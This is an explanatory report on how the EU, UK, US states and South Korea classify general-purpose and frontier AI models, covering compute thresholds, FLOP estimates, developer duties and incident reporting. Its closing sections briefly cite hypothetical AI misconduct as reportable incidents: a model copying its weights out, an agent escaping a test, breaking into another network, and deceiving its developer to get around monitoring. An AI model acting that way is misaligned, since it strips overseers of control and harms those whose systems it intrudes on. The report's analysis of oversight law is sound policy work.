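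The legal effect became less precise. Under the draft, a model above the threshold would have been presumed general-purpose, and one below it presumed not to be, unless there was evidence to the contrary. The criterion now only indicates an answer, which makes it harder to say who has to prove what.

The AI Office said in the draft that it did not classify models by testing their breadth because benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models, were "still too immature" to be reliable for this purpose. The final guidelines leave open the possibility that the Commission will use benchmarks later.

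### Britain's three types

In its 2024 response on AI regulation, the UK government divided advanced AI into three types:

1. Highly capable general-purpose AI: foundation models that handle many kinds of task at least as well as "today's most advanced models".
2. Highly capable narrow AI: foundation models that reach the same level on "a narrow set of tasks", normally in one field such as biology.
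3. Agentic AI: technologies that can "competently complete tasks over long timeframes and with multiple steps", for example by browsing the internet or writing and running code.

These are categories for planning policy, and no duties depend on them. That may explain why they contain no numbers and are loosely defined. "Today's most advanced models" meant those of February 2024, and the best models of that year would not qualify if "today" meant December 2026. The response defines foundation models as adaptable to a wide range of tasks, which makes a narrow foundation model sound like a contradiction. The most charitable reading is that developers could adapt such a model to many tasks within its field. The types also overlap, since an agent can run on a general-purpose model and use a narrow model as a tool. By 2026, the leading general-purpose models were working as agents themselves.

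The government considered new binding duties only for general-purpose models. It left narrow systems to the existing regulators for the time being, because a narrow system usually falls within one regulator's field. For example, a model that reads medical scans falls under the medicines regulator, which understands the consequences of a missed tumour. The policy has not changed much since. The present government said in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a UK Parliament written answer of 28 September, that existing regulators deal with most AI systems "at the point of use".

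The argument is weaker for narrow models that are dangerous before anyone puts them into a product. The same 2024 response warns that somebody could misuse a drug-discovery model to create harmful compounds. A medicines regulator assesses drugs that companies want to sell, so it would not review compounds made to cause harm.

Two parliamentary committees returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) distinguishes "frontier AI" from ordinary tools because it can "serve many purposes" instead of doing one job. It uses "frontier" for the most capable models, so its description combines breadth with capability, much as the government's first type does. The Joint Committee on Human Rights calls AI as a whole "a general purpose technology" to explain why a committee with a broad remit should study it. This describes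 the technology's place in society, in the way that electricity is general-purpose, and it is true even if most individual AI systems are narrow. The committee discusses foundation models separately. Neither committee's wording would help a developer classify a borderline model.

### The American definitions

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" by five features. The model was trained on "broad data", generally used self-supervision, had "at least tens of billions of parameters" and was "applicable across a wide range of contexts". It also showed, or could easily be modified to show, "high levels of performance" at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model with these features met the definition even if the finished product had safeguards.

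This definition covers much less than the EU's. A large chatbot with no dangerous abilities would be a general-purpose model under the EU rules but would not have been a dual-use foundation model under the order. The order's definition was also harder to apply, because a developer can count parameters before training starts but can't know whether a model is dangerous until somebody has tested it. The order therefore set provisional compute thresholds for its reporting duties. The threshold was only 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and much higher for other models.

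California's SB 53 defines a foundation model as one trained "on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The definition sets no minimum size and does not mention danger. Its second condition depends on the developer's purpose, whereas the EU definition depends on the generality the model displays. The difference could matter if a company tries to build a specialized model and ends up with a broader one. The EU definition would cover that model, but in California the company could argue that it never designed the model for generality. It would seldom need to, because SB 53's duties start only with "frontier models", which are foundation models above a much higher compute threshold.

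### Six hard cases

The table applies these tests to six models. The biology, weather and game-playing models are each assumed to have taken 10²⁴ FLOP to train and to do only what their names suggest. The small chatbot has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, like the model in the Commission's sample. The Commission's examples cover the weather and game-playing models, and the other classifications are inferred from the wording of each test.

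| Model | EU | UK types of 2024 | US order of 2023 (revoked) | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology model | Probably narrow | Highly capable narrow AI, if among the best | Doubtful under the definition, but above the reporting line for biological data | Probably not a foundation model |
| Weather model | Narrow | Highly capable narrow AI, if among the best | Outside | Not a foundation model |
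| Game-playing model | Narrow | Highly capable narrow AI, if among the best | Outside | Not a foundation model |
| Small chatbot | Narrow by the shortcut, but general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks | None of the three, unless it matches the best models | Outside, because it has too few parameters | Foundation model, but without duties |
| General model fine-tuned for law | Usually still general-purpose | Highly capable general-purpose AI, if it matches the best models | Inside, if large and dangerous enough or easily made so | Probably a foundation model; duties only above the higher threshold |
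| Agent built on a rented model | A system; the rented model is general-purpose | Agentic AI | Definition applies to the rented model | Definition applies to the rented model |

The tests give the same results for weather and games but differ on the other four. Even a model that beats every human at hundreds of video games would probably count as narrow in the EU, since the Commission treats playing video games as a narrow set of tasks.

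A model that designs proteins or predicts the effects of genetic mutations doesn't generate language in the ordinary sense. The Commission chose language as a criterion because people use it to communicate and reason about anything. A DNA sequence can't be used that way, even though it is a string of letters and the Commission counts computer code as text. The developer therefore probably has no duties under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, however dangerous the model might be if misused. The 2023 US executive order would have required a report on the same model because it set a separate threshold for biological data.

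A test of generality is therefore a poor way to find dangerous specialized models, and a government worried about pathogens needs a separate rule for such models. The EU classification could also change with the product. If the developer merges the model with a language model so that scientists can question it in English, the combined model can generate text, and the developer has to reassess how many distinct tasks it can do.

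Compute is a weaker guide to whether a small chatbot is general-purpose, because a developer can give a small model broad abilities with little compute. In distillation, a company trains a small model on answers from a large one, and the small model picks up some of the large one's abilities. Under the European Commission's method, the developer counts only the operations that directly update the small model's parameters, not the compute that went into the large one. A chatbot made this way could write letters, translate, summarise and answer questions about history while its counted compute stays below 10²³ FLOP.

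The chatbot's developer can't safely rely on the number alone. If the chatbot competently does a wide range of tasks, it meets the legal definition and the duties apply, although the word "exceptionally" in the guidelines suggests that the AI Office does not expect many such cases. It would be sensible for the developer to test the model on varied tasks before release and keep the results. In California the same chatbot would probably meet the definition of a foundation model, but no duties would follow from that.

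If a software firm trains a general-purpose model further on judgments and contracts, the model gets better at legal work but can still explain a recipe or fix a spreadsheet. The European Commission stated in an earlier set of questions and answers that a model can have significant generality even if someone has fine-tuned it to be particularly good in one domain. Marketing the firm's model as a "legal model" would not make it narrow. It could become narrow if the training destroyed most of its other abilities, but the firm would have to show that.

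The software firm need not worry much about this, because EU law normally leaves the duties for the model with the original developer. The firm takes on duties for its modification only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which few firms could afford when the original is large. Under the American order, it would also have mattered whether someone could easily modify the legal model to help with weapons or hacking. That might well have been possible with a large and capable base model, even if the lawyers using it never noticed such an ability.

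An insurance start-up pays for access to a developer's model and builds an agent on it that reads claims, requests missing documents and drafts decisions. The start-up has not trained a model itself. Under the distinction in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agent is a system rather than a model, and the developer has the EU duties for general-purpose models. The American definitions also apply to models, so they would not cover the agent either.

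Only the UK has a category for the product itself. Such a category is useful because the instructions, tools and permissions that the start-up adds are not part of the model, yet they may determine whether the agent drafts a letter or sends money to the wrong person. But the UK category has no duties attached, so British authorities would treat the agent as they treat other insurance software.

Generality also matters to the start-up in another part of EU law, where a system's intended purpose decides whether it is "high-risk". Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, as Mayer Brown explains it, a company that presents its system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses will be treated as intending those uses. A start-up that advertises "an agent for any office task" could therefore have a high-risk system because a customer might use it to rank job applicants. One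 that clearly limits its agent to drafting letters about car insurance would have a better case that its system is not high-risk. The rules for most high-risk uses apply from December 2027. Since August 2026 the start-up has also had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, and under the Commission's guidelines an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting.

### What the classification costs a developer

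In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence. The developer of a narrow model has none of these duties, but may have others if the finished product has a high-risk use.

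Wrongly treating a broad model as narrow is the more serious mistake, because the company may find, when the AI Office writes to it, that it has neglected every duty for general-purpose models. A company that wrongly treats its transcription model as general-purpose only does some unnecessary paperwork. According to Mätzler, the office's first requests for information, in August 2026, showed that it expected developers to have already checked their models against the criteria. A developer with a borderline model therefore has good reason to record how it estimated the compute, which tasks it tested and why it reached its conclusion, even if it concludes that the rules don't apply.

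Developers in Britain do not need to decide whether a model is general-purpose, because no statute depends on the answer. Developers in California usually do not need to either, because SB 53 imposes no duties on them for models far below its higher compute threshold, whether or not those models are general-purpose.

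## Choosing which models get stricter rules

Most general-purpose models are ordinary products, so checking every one for its ability to help with a biological attack would waste a great deal of effort. Governments therefore reserve their heaviest duties, such as assessing catastrophic risks, for a small group of models. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all use training compute to pick that group. Their thresholds are a hundred or a thousand times higher than the 10²³ FLOP that the EU uses to identify general-purpose models.

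### The lines in the law

| Jurisdiction | Compute line | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but developers can contest the result and the Commission can add models below the line | In force |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | Heaviest duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same revenue line as California | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
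| South Korea | 10²⁶ FLOP or more | Cutting-edge technology, and likely broad effects on fundamental rights | In force, with a grace period of at least a year |

Under the EU's AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still has that figure. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described it as an initial threshold meant to cover the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing at the time.

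A developer must estimate its total before the main training run begins. If it expects to exceed the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks under the European Commission's *Article 52*, so a notification can arrive months before the model is finished. The developer may argue in the notification that its model is an exception, for example by forecasting benchmark scores well below those of the best models. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for an exception, because it considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk and the developer still has to manage it.

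The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in the Act's *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, include the number of parameters, the training data and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

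California's SB 53 has two tiers of developers. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. An investor-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the most capable models in the world and have only the lighter duties. The revenue threshold was $100 million in an earlier version of the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the increase was one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns.

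New York's legislature first chose a spending test. The original bill covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul thought the bill lacked "adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law. The amendments replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The compute threshold in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also matches California's.

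South Korea has the narrowest rule. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists three conditions, all of which a model must meet: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, cutting-edge technology, and a likely widespread and significant impact on fundamental rights. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met them. This is odd, because the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research centre, had already counted three models that met California's thresholds, and California's compute threshold is practically the same as South Korea's. Either Korean officials had lower estimates of those models' compute, or they thought that even the leading chatbots failed one of the other conditions. Nobody has yet had to argue over whether a model meets the conditions,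 because the ministry in charge is postponing most investigations and fines for at least a year, as the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* notes.

### Estimating compute: three examples

The table gives the training compute of three models, estimated from published figures with the usual rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × training tokens. Two are versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and the third is V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

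| Model | Calculation | Training compute | EU line (10²⁵) | California, New York and South Korea (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Below | Below |

Only the EU's presumption catches any of them, and it catches only the largest Llama.

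DeepSeek-V3 has the most parameters of the three models, 671 billion, but used the least training compute. It is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and the formula counts only those because the others do no arithmetic for that token. Using the total instead would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put V3 far above the EU line.

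The formula covers a plain training run, but the legal total can be larger. In the EU, developers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the production of private synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model wrote. They even have to count the examples they threw away. Suppose Meta had used the 405-billion-parameter model to write 5 trillion tokens of private examples and kept a tenth of them as part of the smaller model's 15 trillion. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this would add:

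2 × 405 billion × 5 trillion ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The smaller model's total would rise from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. The developer would not have to count the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model, or the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or synthetic data that anyone can download.

California's statute counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It doesn't mention synthetic data, so the same model could have different totals under California and EU rules. President Biden's 2023 order also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

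The Commission's 30% margin of error also matters at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

### The case for compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use long before it knows what the model can do. In its examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in training. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, or nearly four months on 20,000 chips. A developer has to reserve the chips and find the money before starting a run that large, so a regulator can ask for notice while there is still time to prepare tests.

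The cost of training also keeps most developers below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A university department or a small software firm can be confident that it is under the limit without hiring a lawyer. Compute also has some connection to ability, because developers who train larger models on more data have usually ended up with more capable ones. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but has not found a better measure that is as easy to apply.

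Training compute is harder to dispute than a benchmark score, but only if the records are accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it examines has an independent technical way to verify the compute a developer reports or to detect an unreported training run. A regulator could ask for cloud bills and chip logs, but it would need to know that the run had happened.

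Outsiders have even less information. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed releases from companies with enough chips for large training runs. For less-known developers, it searched benchmark results for models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to be above that threshold, such as the original GPT-4. This is a sensible way to build a list of candidates, but the benchmark search infers compute from ability, which is the reverse of the inference the laws rely on. Both inferences get weaker as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute.

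### What compute misses

The best-known example of this is R1, which DeepSeek built on its V3 model and released in January 2025. R1 is a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models such as R1 as closing in on American frontier models released only months before. Yet training V3 took only a third of the compute needed to reach the EU line, so the additional training that produced R1 would have had to use twice as much compute as V3 did to reach it.

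A model at a fixed threshold of training operations gradually becomes more capable than one at the same threshold when lawmakers set it, partly because better data, designs and training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's outputs, has a similar effect because the EU's method doesn't count the large model's training toward the small model's total.

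A count of training operations may also understate the effect of reinforcement learning. After the main training run, the developer has the model attempt many tasks, such as mathematics problems, and a program strengthens whatever led to good answers. The laws can count these operations, and California's does so explicitly. But the total gives every operation equal weight, and one spent practising software engineering may improve a model's hacking much more than one spent predicting the next word of a web page. Reinforcement learning can also go on for a long time, so the Commission expects developers to keep monitoring their totals throughout a model's life.

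None of the four laws counts the compute a model uses when it runs. If a user lets the 405-billion-parameter Llama write 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, instead of 1,000, the longer answer takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly two billionths of what the model took to train. If the extra reasoning lets the model solve a problem it would otherwise have failed, its useful ability has increased without any change in its legal classification.

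These objections show that a compute threshold will miss some dangerous models. They are weaker as arguments against using compute at all, because a government can add another way to reach those models. The EU, for example, can designate models as having systemic risk. Under the Act, a model that matches the most capable ones has systemic risk whatever its compute, but the Commission's guidelines presume that risk only when a model crosses a compute threshold. An efficient model like R1 could still be missed unless its developer comes forward or the Commission notices it. California's legislators acknowledged the problem in the text of SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might then need another law.

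Kim and Omar (2025) go further in *통합적 접근의 명암*, a Korean-language report for the think tank ITIF. They argue that South Korea's compute threshold, like its labelling rules, will add paperwork without making companies more accountable. That seems too strong as a criticism of the threshold alone, because the amount of paperwork depends on the duties it triggers, and a threshold that applies to almost no one doesn't create much.

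### How many models cross each line

In July 2024, just before the AI Act entered into force, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported using more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it: Inflection-2, from the American company Inflection. Researchers estimated that a few others had passed that level, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

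By April 2025, there were about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶, according to estimates in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). If the trends continue, the same paper expects these totals at the end of 2028:

| Line | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

According to the paper, these are not forecasts of how many models each law will cover. A developer might not offer its model in Europe, for instance, or might persuade the Commission that the model is an exception. Epoch AI separately projected more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, and thinks such growth could make the threshold hard to administer after a few years.

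The growth matters because regulators have limited staff. The AI Office might examine 30 models closely, but with 165 it would have to choose among them, and many would be well behind the best. The same fixed threshold could still miss an efficient new model. Raising it to 10²⁶, a recommendation that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites, would reduce the number of models covered but miss even more of the efficient ones.

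### Other ways to choose

Lawmakers are worried about what models can do, so the most direct alternative is to test their abilities. The voluntary American scheme does this with classified tests of hacking ability. Such tests can catch an efficient model that any compute threshold would miss, and spare a large model that turns out to be harmless. But the model has to exist first, and by then employees may already be using it or a foreign government may have stolen it. Because the American tests are classified, a developer can't easily predict the result. Hacking tests also provide little information about a model's abilities in biology. Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that developers would avoid looking for dangerous abilities also applies, unless the government runs the tests itself.

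The number of users matters for harms that grow with use, such as biased career advice from a chatbot. Annex XIII of the AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the Commission's research centre, also covers the subject. But user numbers are a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, because one user may be enough to make a pathogen. They are also unknown before release, and often afterwards for open-weight models.

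Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts. It is a good basis for deciding how heavy a company's duties should be, because it shows which companies can afford a compliance department. But it is a poor measure of danger, and California sensibly uses it only together with compute.

Spending is closer to the activity that lawmakers want to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold applies to a company's annual research spending, while California's vetoed SB 1047 used the cost of training a single model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, from 2027 a regulator would have set the compute threshold, and a model would also have had to cost more than $100 million to train at average market prices for cloud computing.

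A dollar threshold covers different models as computing prices change. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the 56 million chip-hours needed for 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $112 million, which puts the model above the threshold. If the price falls to $1.50, the same run costs $84 million and the model is exempt. This suits a government that wants to watch only the most advanced developers. But it is a mistake if the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, because an equally dangerous model becomes exempt once its training cost falls below the threshold.

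### A threshold that moves

The UK government's 2024 response on AI regulation suggested forecasting a model's abilities from its training compute and from benchmarks in risky areas, and adjusting the thresholds as the technology advanced. Before training, a regulator could use compute to identify which models to examine, and later use tests to decide which of them should get the stricter rules. To catch a model like R1, the regulator would also have to test some models below the compute threshold. Britain has not legislated, so nobody has tried the idea there.

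The EU already has part of this arrangement. The Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "the most advanced models" to rise over time. A developer whose model crossed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would have a much better argument for an exception now than it did then. Its legal position may also have changed because of what its competitors released, even though its own model is the same.

Whether the threshold for stricter rules should rise over time depends on the harm. The Commission has mentioned "potential societal adaptation" as one reason the list of systemic-risk models may change. Adaptation is plausible for hacking, because software companies can use new models to find and fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit. It is less plausible for biological weapons. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen in 2026 will be just as useful for that in 2029, even if much better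 models exist by then, unless governments have improved their controls on materials or their defences against disease. A government could reasonably let the general threshold rise as the best models improve, but keep a fixed threshold, based on tests, for biology.

Someone also needs the power to change the thresholds. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper published by the Tony Blair Institute from a group it convened, recommended leaving thresholds to specialist authorities because Parliament would be too slow to keep up. The AI Act gives the Commission this power but sets no formula or timetable for using it. California's legislators considered letting the Attorney General adjust the scope of SB 53 by regulation, then removed that power from the bill. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year. It has to consider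 whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and are not binding on the Legislature.

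## What developers must do

Developers of covered models must document them, test them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Most of these duties come from three laws. The EU's AI Act imposes four duties on developers of all general-purpose models and four more on those whose models pose systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only above a much higher compute threshold and focus on "catastrophic risk". Both states define this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

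The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) did not change Articles 53 and 55, which contain the eight duties, but it amended Article 56, on codes of practice. The Commission now decides whether a code covers the duties, after considering the opinion of a board of member states, and it can no longer make a code generally valid across the EU.

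### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short and general. Article 55, for example, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" but does not define "adequate". The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for developers of any general-purpose model. The third and longest chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

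Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Developers that refuse to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI still have the same legal duties. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Signatories know in advance roughly what the AI Office will ask for, while Meta, which refused to sign, has to persuade the office that its own methods are good enough.

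### Documents about the model and its data

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that covers the model's design, its training and testing, its evaluation results, and the computing power and energy used to train it. The developer gives this file to the AI Office or a national authority on request, but not to the public, so its main use is to let a regulator investigate a problem without reconstructing the model's history. The Code includes a standard form for it.

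Developers must give a second set of documents to firms that build products on the model. These documents must give the firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them meet their own legal duties. A firm building a hospital's note-taking tool, for example, would learn what kinds of input the model accepts, how long a transcript can be, and which uses the developer forbids. It might not learn how often the model omits an allergy when summarising a consultation, because the developer may never have tested that. Signatories of the Code also agree to answer these firms' requests for more information, normally within 14 days. A firm that thinks a developer has broken the rules can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*.

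Developers do not have to produce either set of documents for a model released under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. This exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

The copyright policy protects the people whose work developers train on. EU law generally allows companies to copy works for analysis if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder hasn't objected. The policy must explain how the developer finds and respects such objections. Under the Code, this includes obeying robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated programs should not visit. Signatories also promise not to get around paywalls, to avoid known piracy sites, to reduce the risk that the model reproduces protected works, and to name a contact for complaints. The Act doesn't require developers to publish the policy.

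The developer must publish a summary of its training data. In the AI Office's template, it lists the main public datasets, the types of private and synthetic data, and the internet domains that supplied the most scraped text, normally the top 10% by volume. A newspaper could learn from the summary that its website was a major source, which might help it decide whether to negotiate or sue. It couldn't learn which articles the developer used. Outside researchers could use the summary to look for gaps, such as languages that barely appear.

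SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish a "transparency report" when they release a frontier model, but have no equivalent of the technical file, the copyright policy or the data summary. For a developer with revenue below the $500 million threshold, the report covers only basic facts: the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, the developer's website and a way to contact it. These facts would help a customer choose a model but provide little evidence about whether it is safe.

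### Testing and safety frameworks

*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with methods that reflect "the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to get past the model's safeguards or make it do something dangerous. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks from developing, releasing or using the model.

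The Code names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, decides whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards or holds back the model if it is not. It must generally also bring in independent evaluators. It records all this in a "model report" and sends it to the AI Office around the time of release. The office can then check whether the signatory's conclusion follows from its tests.

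The two American laws put the safety framework at the centre. A framework typically works by a series of if-then rules, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, break into steps:

1. The developer states how much risk it will tolerate, as a probability and a severity of harm.
2. It chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as the share of steps in a laboratory procedure that a novice can complete with the model's help.
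3. It chooses a measure of its safeguards, such as the share of dangerous requests that its filters block.
4. It sets a pair of thresholds. If the novice's score goes above the first, the filters must reach the second.
5. If the filters fall short, it pauses development or release until they are good enough.

For example, a developer might decide that once novices can complete 40% of the steps, its filters must block 99.9% of attempts to get help with them. These figures are illustrative. A useful framework would also explain why that block rate keeps the remaining risk tolerable.

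SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but lets them choose the thresholds. Under the text on AGORA, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessors and internal use of models. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lists the same ten subjects but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. That wording might give New York a stronger case against a developer whose framework is vague, though no court has considered it.

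In both states, large developers must add to the transparency report a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Neither law clearly requires outside evaluation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

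Large developers must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York, the new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to a different schedule. The summaries are confidential and cover a risk that documents issued at release miss, because a company may use a model for its own research for months before any customer sees it.

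### Security of the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Article 55 therefore requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure", which would include the data centres that hold it. The Code sets a more specific aim, which is to protect at least against criminals, other attackers who do not work for a government, and insiders.

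To secure model weights, a developer mainly sets up working controls, such as limits on which employees can access the weights and alarms for unusually large transfers, and the AI Office sees a description of these controls. California and New York require large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they secure unreleased weights. A developer may remove details that would help an attacker, but under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

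### Incident reports and the missing definition

The developer of a model with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident in Article 3(49) as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
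- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

But the duty in Article 55 falls on developers of *models*, which the Act distinguishes from systems. The Act has no separate definition of a serious incident for models.

The mismatch matters least when a finished product hurts someone. If the hospital's note-taking tool leaves out a penicillin allergy and the patient dies, a system has malfunctioned and led to a listed harm. The developer may still not find out, because the software firm and the hospital hold the evidence. The mismatch matters much more if someone steals the weights. Because no system has malfunctioned and nobody has been hurt yet, a literal reader could conclude there is nothing to report, even though the AI Office would want to know immediately. An unreleased agent that escapes from a test falls somewhere in between.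 The AI Office could argue that a model with tools and instructions is a system, but the developer could reply that the break-in caused none of the four harms.

A court might well interpret Article 55 more generously, since a reporting duty for model developers makes little sense if it covers only other companies' products. That would still leave developers guessing which events count. The Code gives its signatories a clearer rule. They report when they learn that their model was involved, within these deadlines:

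| Event | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The second row covers the stolen weights. But the Code is voluntary and cannot amend the Act, so a company that has not signed it can still rely on the narrower definition.

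The EU has had two chances to deal with this. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covered only high-risk systems and expressly excluded reports under Article 55. The 2026 amendments then replaced one definition in Article 3 and added two, but left the definition of a serious incident unchanged. They also require a company that builds a high-risk system on its own model, in most cases, to report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. This puts more reports in one place, but the reports are still about systems rather than models.

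California and New York avoid the problem by defining a "critical safety incident" in terms of frontier models, but their definition has a different weakness: most of it depends on someone getting hurt. Theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only incident that counts before any harm occurs is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's network and copied its files might therefore not be reportable in either state unless it had also deceived its developer.

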